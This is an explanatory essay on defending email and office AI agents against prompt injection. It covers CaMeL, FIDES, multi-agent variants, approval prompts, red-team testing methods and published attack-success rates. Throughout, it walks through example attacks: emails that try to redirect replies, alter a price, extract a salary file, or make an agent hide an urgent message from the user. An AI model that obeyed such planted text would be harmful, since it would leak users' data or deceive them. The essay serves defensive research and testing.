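### CaMeL: write the program before reading the mail

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model refers by name to the values that the quarantined model extracts, but never reads them.

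Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a weakness in this design. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can supply a different one. The assistant then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

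1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It has not read any emails or files.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter stores the value with labels, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
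4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. A policy might always allow searches but allow sending only to a trusted address, and otherwise ask the user.

In Bob's case, the address came from notes that outsiders could edit, so the interpreter would ask Dana before sending anything. It would ask regardless of how the notes were worded or whether anyone recognised an attack.

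The quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so it can be smaller and might even run on Dana's own computer. The company providing the larger model would then receive her request but not her mail. But someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts that ordinary users could do this well.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove where data can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

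### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planner has to set out every step in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose one step at a time but hides untrusted text from it.

Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If one item has the set of permitted readers $R_1$ and another has $R_2$, only people in both sets may read something made from both items:

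$$R=R_1\cap R_2$$

For example, if only Dana and the finance director may read a note, and only Dana and a supplier may read an email, then only Dana may read a summary of both.

Software then enforces two policies. The action policy lets the assistant take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence it. The disclosure policy lets the assistant send data only if every recipient is in $R$. The disclosure policy alone would limit what an action could reveal, but would not stop an attacker from triggering the action.

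An ordinary assistant would soon become useless under the action policy, because reading one outside email puts untrusted data in its context, and everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing each untrusted field with a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading its contents. A developer can also relax the policy for parts of a call, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

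Sometimes the next step depends on what an email contains. If Dana asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to her calendar, the planner must determine whether there are any. It can send that question to a quarantined model that can output only yes or no, so the model cannot pass on instructions from the email. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and time into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email can still create a false appointment, but it cannot start a different action.

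FIDES controls the data inside each tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the assistant makes. Paul's attack on Claude used a leak of that kind. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such leaks would rule out most outside communication after the assistant had read anything private.

### Tracing one request

Suppose Dana is buying desks and tells her assistant, "Reply to the supplier with the agreed price." The assistant searches her email and finds three messages. In the first, the supplier asks for confirmation. In the second, the finance director gives the agreed price as £18,400. The third is from an attacker, and it gives the price as £21,400, names a new address for replies, and asks for the salary file.

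In a system like CaMeL, the privileged model would already have written a program along these lines:

```
supplier = find_contact("desk supplier")
emails = search_mail("desk order, agreed price")
price = ask_quarantined_model("Find the agreed price", emails, type=number)
send_email(to=supplier.address, body="The agreed price is £" + price)
```

The three parts of the attack have different outcomes:

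| What the hostile email tries to do | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the salary file | Blocked | The program never opens the file, and the model that reads the email has no tools |
| Redirect the reply | Blocked | The address comes from Dana's contacts, not from the email |
| Change the price | May succeed | The program takes the price from whatever the search returns |

If the quarantined model chooses the wrong figure, the assistant still follows the plan and sends a price to the supplier Dana intended, but that price is £3,000 too high. An out-of-date quotation could cause the same error without any attacker.

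Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy for such cases, which would also require the content of a message to be trusted. That would block the false price, but also any genuine price that appears only in the supplier's email. Taking the figure from a signed order or the finance system would work better. If neither exists, the software could show Dana both prices and their senders before it sends anything.

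The disclosure policy blocks the correct reply as well, because only Dana and the finance director may read the note with the correct price. The developer could waive the policy here, since Dana asked the assistant to tell the supplier the price. But the note might also mention the most the company would pay, and a misled model could return that number instead. Asking Dana to confirm the figure deals with both risks, provided she reads the question.

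### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each assistant completed when not under attack. The averages weight the four environments equally.

| Environment | Ordinary assistant, no policies | Ordinary assistant, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
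| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES, so hiding text from the planner, as FIDES does, was not enough by itself. With policies, no attacks succeeded against either assistant, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged.

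Although the attacks were fixed, the result of zero is stronger evidence than it would normally be, because the policies depend on labels rather than wording, so rephrasing an attack would not help it evade them. However, a wrong label would let an attack through. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labelling its own mail would not know which fields attacks would use.

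Some of the lost usefulness is unavoidable because many banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which the action policy is meant to prevent. The next step depended on untrusted content in 43.8% of banking tasks but only 5% of workspace tasks, so the design should suit an office assistant better than these averages suggest.

The rest of the loss comes from the model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. When Costa and colleagues switched the policies off, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary assistant.

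Papers disagree on how well CaMeL completes ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. In the tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the model keep choosing its next step, completed 59 of those tasks but let a few attacks through.

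*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Without security policies, CaMeL did about as well on banking tasks as the study's own system, Randori. With policies, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks, while Randori, whose protection is always on, completed roughly twice as many. A usefulness score for CaMeL therefore means little unless it was measured with the policies on.

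*Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which holds back risky effects at the boundary between the agent and other software, completed 84.6% of tasks with Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 87.0% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued after one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, but those with two or more held actions kept 62%.

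All three studies promoted a rival to CaMeL, and adapting someone else's system to a new test can lower its score. Still, all three found that CaMeL's strictest settings considerably reduce its performance. Results from the newer designs suggest that much of this loss comes from how CaMeL enforces its limits, rather than from having limits at all.

Developers can now use some of this work without building it themselves. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and described the release in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. The company's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for Microsoft's command-line coding assistant and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

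### Several agents, later requests and open screens

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent pass work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can hijack such a group even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. One agent correctly treats retrieved text as untrusted but includes it in a message to another agent, which treats the whole message as instructions from its user. In the paper's demonstration, agents asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants also sent it to an outsider.

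Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The standard attacks rarely exposed the gap, so a company relying on that test alone would probably have missed it.

Text can also lose its label in storage, for example when an assistant saves a summary of a hostile email and reads it a week later. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on stored results from one request to the next, and fixes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. Saved text also weakens the Rule of Two if a team applies the rule to each session separately and lets the text pass between sessions.

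Fixed plans are hardest to write for assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches in advance for everything the screen might show. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

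An attacker could not add new steps to these plans but could still choose between existing ones, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan had a step for dismissing. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. An email assistant can have the same weakness. If Dana's program confirms the order once the supplier has accepted, a forged acceptance will trigger that confirmation.

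### Asking a person to approve

Most of these designs ask the user when the policy gives no clear answer. Asking for approval works well if the requests are rare and Dana has the facts to judge them. For example, she knows whether she meant to write to an unfamiliar address, which the software may have no way to determine.

Asking users to approve each action works badly as a routine. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action instead of the user, the default in most plans for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Before the change, the company ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked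 89% of such commands.

Anthropic also found that the refusal rate fell to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. In everyday use, people approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone is weak evidence, but together with the study it suggests that many people have stopped reading the requests.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product outperforms its users, and a programmer judging a technical command is in a different position from Dana judging an email. A gap this large still makes it hard to defend a system that relies on frequent approvals. If a reviewer this inattentive checked everything the classifier let through, and the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the share of dangerous commands missed would fall only from 11% to 9.5%.

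Labels can make approval requests rarer and easier to judge. Microsoft proposes asking the user only when it matters, such as when an action would reveal information to someone who lacks access to it, and showing where the data came from. Dana learns almost nothing from "Allow email?", but "Send £21,400 to the supplier? This figure comes from a sender you have never written to" gives her a reason to stop.

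In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A run of blocked actions is a sign that something unusual is happening, so a question at that point is more likely to deserve attention.

### Whether better-trained models make this unnecessary

People who prefer to rely on training argue that these designs take away what makes an assistant useful. If Dana says, "Deal with whatever Priya asks for in her email," the next step depends on what the email says, so a plan fixed beforehand cannot include it. Training needs no policies or labels, and it leaves the assistant free to change its plan when a search turns up something unexpected.

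A capable model that reads everything can also detect problems that an isolated planner cannot. It might find two prices for the desks, identify one as coming from a stranger, and check with Dana which is right. CaMeL's planner never reads either email, and its quarantined model could report the conflict only if the program included an instruction to do so.

Recent results support this position. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code with auto mode on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The attempts reused the same 72 scenarios, so they were less varied than 720 separate scenarios would have been, and the test measured the models and the classifier together. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious software package presented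 as an ordinary step in setting up a project.

Training has also worked less well on less predictable tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that change as the agent works. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, succeeded 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and the model's usefulness under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%. It still did better than the other defences tested, which supports the complaint that many defences work badly when a task changes.

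Fixed limits on what an assistant can do still apply when the model makes a mistake. If the mail software blocks data from being sent to addresses outside the user's contacts, it does so however an attacker words the email. Testing can show that a model resisted every attack someone tried, but not how it will respond to the next one. An auditor can read the software's rule and check that the software applies it, which nobody can yet do for a model's judgement.

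The two approaches conflict less than this debate suggests, because better models also reduce the drawbacks of the designs. FIDES lost less usefulness with o1, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the penalty for using multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved. The limits also don't have to cover every action. Dana's employer could let a well-trained model search and summarise freely, and apply fixed rules only to actions that send data out, spend money or delete something, where mistakes are hardest to undo. Dana would keep most of the flexibility for everyday questions.

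## Testing the defences and reading the scores

Dana's employer has to attack its own assistant to find out whether its chosen mix of training and fixed rules works. A published score comes from tests on someone else's model, tools and mailbox, and changing any of these can change the result.

### A test for one company's assistant

Testers should work on a copy of the assistant with the same model, settings and permissions as the real one. They should connect it to a mailbox of invented messages and replace the tools that send mail or delete files with versions that only record the call.

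Before starting, testers should write down what the attacker knows and how many emails the attacker can send. A stranger who sends one message is a much weaker opponent than a former employee who knows the system instructions and has practised on a copy of the system for a week. A result such as "2% of attacks succeeded" means little without this information.

Each of the four classes needs its own test. For each, the table gives a sign of success and a harmless case that an overcautious defence would probably get wrong.

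| Class | The attack succeeds if | Harmless case to include |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the text | The assistant acts on the order or changes its answer because of it | A colleague's genuine request, which the assistant should report to Dana |
| Imitation of system formatting | The assistant treats part of an email as a message from Dana or the system | An email that quotes a chat log or a piece of code |
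| Manipulation of retrieval and ranking | The planted email displaces a genuine one or puts a false figure in the answer | A new supplier's first email, which the answer needs |
| Widening of access | The assistant opens a file or uses a tool that the request did not call for | A question that really does need a second folder |

The testers should plant the hostile emails in the mailbox and then ask the questions Dana normally asks, so that the retriever has to find them. A log should record how far each email gets. For example, the retriever might return 60% of the hostile emails and the detector might miss 20% of those. If the model obeys 30% of the emails that remain, and the rule on sending mail allows 10% of the resulting calls, the overall success rate is

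$$0.6\times0.2\times0.3\times0.1=0.0036$$

or 0.36%. Each rate has to come from the emails that passed the step before. Multiplying rates from separate tests could give the wrong answer, because emails that evade a detector may be less persuasive to the model, as the LLMail-Inject contest suggested. The log also shows how much depends on each defence. If the company later removed the rule on sending mail, the rate would rise tenfold to 3.6%, although the model and the detector had not changed.

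Ordinary software should decide whether an attack succeeded where possible, for instance by checking the log for a forbidden tool call. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool language models used as graders. Their automated attacker sometimes got a high score without achieving its goal, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

Testers also need runs without attacks, to measure how much ordinary work the defences block and how often the assistant does something wrong when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated office software, made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. In the tests for improper data exposure, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed data in 14.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%. Without runs that contain no attack, a tester could mistake such errors for successful attacks.

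The company should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, system instructions, tools, permissions or retriever. An upgrade can make the system more vulnerable. Deng and colleagues found that newer models were easier to mislead with forged formatting.

### False alarms in a million emails

A detector's scores can look excellent in a test and still be unworkable across a whole company. Suppose a company receives a million emails, 50 of which are attacks, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

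$$0.95\times50=47.5\qquad\qquad0.01\times999{,}950\approx10{,}000$$

The detector catches 47 or 48 attacks, misses two or three, and flags about 10,000 harmless emails. About one flagged email in 212 is an attack, and checking every flagged email for two minutes would take about 335 hours. This detector is better than the one in the earlier example from Dana's department, but it raises nearly four times as many false alarms for each attack it catches, because attacks are rarer here.

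Perfect recall would catch only two or three more attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce false alarms to about 100, and roughly one flagged email in three would then be a real attack. To measure a rate that low, testers need a lot of harmless mail. In a sample of 1,000 harmless emails, a detector with a rate of 0.01% would probably flag nothing, and so would one with a rate of 0.05%.

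The trouble false alarms cause also depends on what happens to a flagged email. If the assistant could still summarise the email but could not send anything while that email was in its context, most false alarms would do little harm.

### Replaying a fixed list of attacks

The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading fixed lists of attacks can be, and it also gives results for each defence. They tested seven of the 12 defences they studied on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, travel and messaging environments, first with the suite's standard attack and then with an automated attacker that revised its text over up to 800 tries per case.

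Four of the seven defences are detectors: Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. MELON runs the model again without the user's request and flags any tool call that the model repeats. The table gives percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised attacks | GPT-5 Mini, revised attacks | Harmless tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
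| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Repeating the user's request | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but revised attacks succeeded in three quarters of cases. A company that relied on the standard attack as its test would have considered the model safe.

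The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, and revised attacks raised it to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested, as did Data Sentinel, a detector that had missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content, failed 98% and 100% of the time.

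A case counted as a success if any of up to 800 tries worked, so these percentages do not mean that nearly every hostile email gets through. The standard attack had only one try, so the gap reflects more tries as well as better attacks. In a contest that was part of the same study, between zero and 44% of individual submissions succeeded, depending on the model and defence.

The defences did slow the attacker down. When an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, it typically took 13 tries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. But PIGuard also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 74% to 39%, which is a large loss in exchange for making an attacker send a few dozen more emails.

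A claim of near-zero attack success is more convincing if the developers attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it works, reported the number of tries, and made it easy for outsiders to attack it too. Even then, Nasr and colleagues argue, failing to break a defence does not prove it secure. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They left out designs such as CaMeL because attacks on a plan fixed in advance would fail in most of their cases. Their results are therefore not evidence against those designs.

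The study also compared people with the automated attacker on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. But by July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had outperformed people. On a private copy of a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A company that tests only by hand is now likely to miss attacks that software would find.

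### Attacks placed straight into the context

The security company Gray Swan organised the competition that OpenAI copied, together with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering office-style tools, programming and computer use.

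To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email is meant to make the model mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

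The organisers inserted each attack at a fixed point in a prepared conversation. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But including novices' failed attempts lowered the rates, as did usually counting attacks that succeeded openly as failures. The percentages are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what would happen in Dana's mailbox.

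*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes another large competition, which tested seven language models of the kind used in agents. Players submitted 194,331 distinct attacks over 13,920 sessions, and 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. The organisers tried every successful attack on all seven models and built a test from the strongest. They left the best attacks out of the public version, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. The withheld attacks were far stronger than the published ones, so a good score on the public version may not mean that a model can resist a skilled attacker.

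Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this competition added no external defences. Another competition, which Andy Zou and others ran at about the same time as LLMail-Inject, also added none, and its data remain unpublished. Such results apply to a model without the detectors and sending rules that a company might put around it. They also leave out the retrieval step, which stops many crude attacks but few well-written ones.

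Newer contests test systems that are closer to real products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition five times between early 2026 and August. The company has also started a public bug bounty against production agents, where participants attack the model together with its surrounding software.

### One average for different attacks

An average over several kinds of attack can hide a serious weakness to one of them. If Dana's assistant resists every attack in three of the classes but widens its access in 40% of the tests for the fourth, the average attack success rate is only 10%, assuming each class has the same number of tests. The average also changes with the number of tests written for each class.

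In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attack success rates on a single model varied so much between scenarios that one overall figure would describe few of them well. An automated attacker made 50 attempts on gpt-oss-20b in each of 21 scenarios. The success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and below 20% in nine, including three where no attack worked.

Results also vary with the tools a model uses. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

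Opus 4.6 also powered an email assistant that members of the public tried to trick into revealing a secret. Willison (2026) reported in June that nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 attempts. The assistant's instructions forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands in response to anything in an email. The result is encouraging for someone in Dana's position, but the test covered only one secret and one set of instructions, and did not measure whether the assistant could be tricked into giving a false summary.

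### How the risk grows with repeated tries

In the earlier example, 100 independent tries with a 1% chance each succeeded at least once about 63% of the time. At 2% per try, the chance is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx0.87$$

or 87%. Real tries are not independent, because an email that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Imagine that 10% of assistants have a weakness that each email exploits 20% of the time, while the other 90% never give way. The average chance per try is still 2%, but after 100 tries the attacker has beaten only about 10% of the assistants.

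On the graphical interface, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some scenarios probably gave way quickly while others resisted almost every attempt.

If an attacker learns from failures, so that the chance per try is 2% for the first 50 emails and 10% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.8%. A defender can also learn, and if the mail system blocks the attacker after 20 suspicious messages, the chance of at least one success is only 33%, assuming independent tries at 2% each. Testers should therefore report the success rate after one try and after several larger numbers of tries, instead of calculating the later rates from the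 first.

### What developers report about their own models

Several developers now publish prompt injection test results when they release a model. The figures below come from OpenAI and The Decoder, a technology news site that reported Anthropic's results. "Within 15 tries" means at least one of 15 attacks on a scenario succeeded.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 5.5% |
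| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test, per try | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test, per try | 0.21% |

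Each company's newer models did much better than its older ones on the same test. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. OpenAI's Gray Swan figures come from 1,810 attacks collected in the competitions up to April 2026, with safeguards on for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan has run several competitions, so the gap between 2.0% and 8.5% is meaningful only if Anthropic used the same attacks and similar safeguards.

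OpenAI's 1,810 attacks are also a fixed list. They are stronger than AgentDojo's templates because skilled people wrote them against recent models, but nobody revised them against GPT-6 Astra. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, a determined attacker's success rate could be well above 8.5%.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores show how much results depend on the test. At a success rate of 0.21% per try, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent tries would be about 3%, so the number of tries alone doesn't explain the 8.5%. The two tests also use different attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to generate its own test, and a model may resist a familiar attacker better than a new one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure how often attempts succeed in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability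 of a real breach.

The result of zero for Opus 5 needs a margin of error. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%. By the same formula, Dana's employer would need about 300 tests with no successful attack to support a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks work, and 300 for each class to make the claim for all four.

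Developers also change their tests and publish the results in different places. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026. Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used an internal test of connections to other software for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too well for it to distinguish between them. Google split its safety reporting for Gemini 3 between a model card and a separate report.

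A buyer should look for results on the exact version the assistant will run, because new versions can follow quickly. For example, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether developers expect to solve the problem

The Decoder contrasts Opus 5's browser results with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but a perfect score on one test is compatible with that admission.

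OpenAI's later report, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), suggests why the company was cautious. It says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Training can make a model harder to deceive, but it may not stop every such attack, since even people with long experience of fraud still fall for some of it.

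The remaining risk also grows with the number of targets. If an attacker sent 15 emails to each of 1,000 employees, and the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 applied to each employee, the attacker could expect to succeed against about 20 of them. That estimate holds even if the employees' results are not independent. It would be lower if the retriever or a sending rule stopped some of the attacks, and higher if the attacker revised the emails after each failure.
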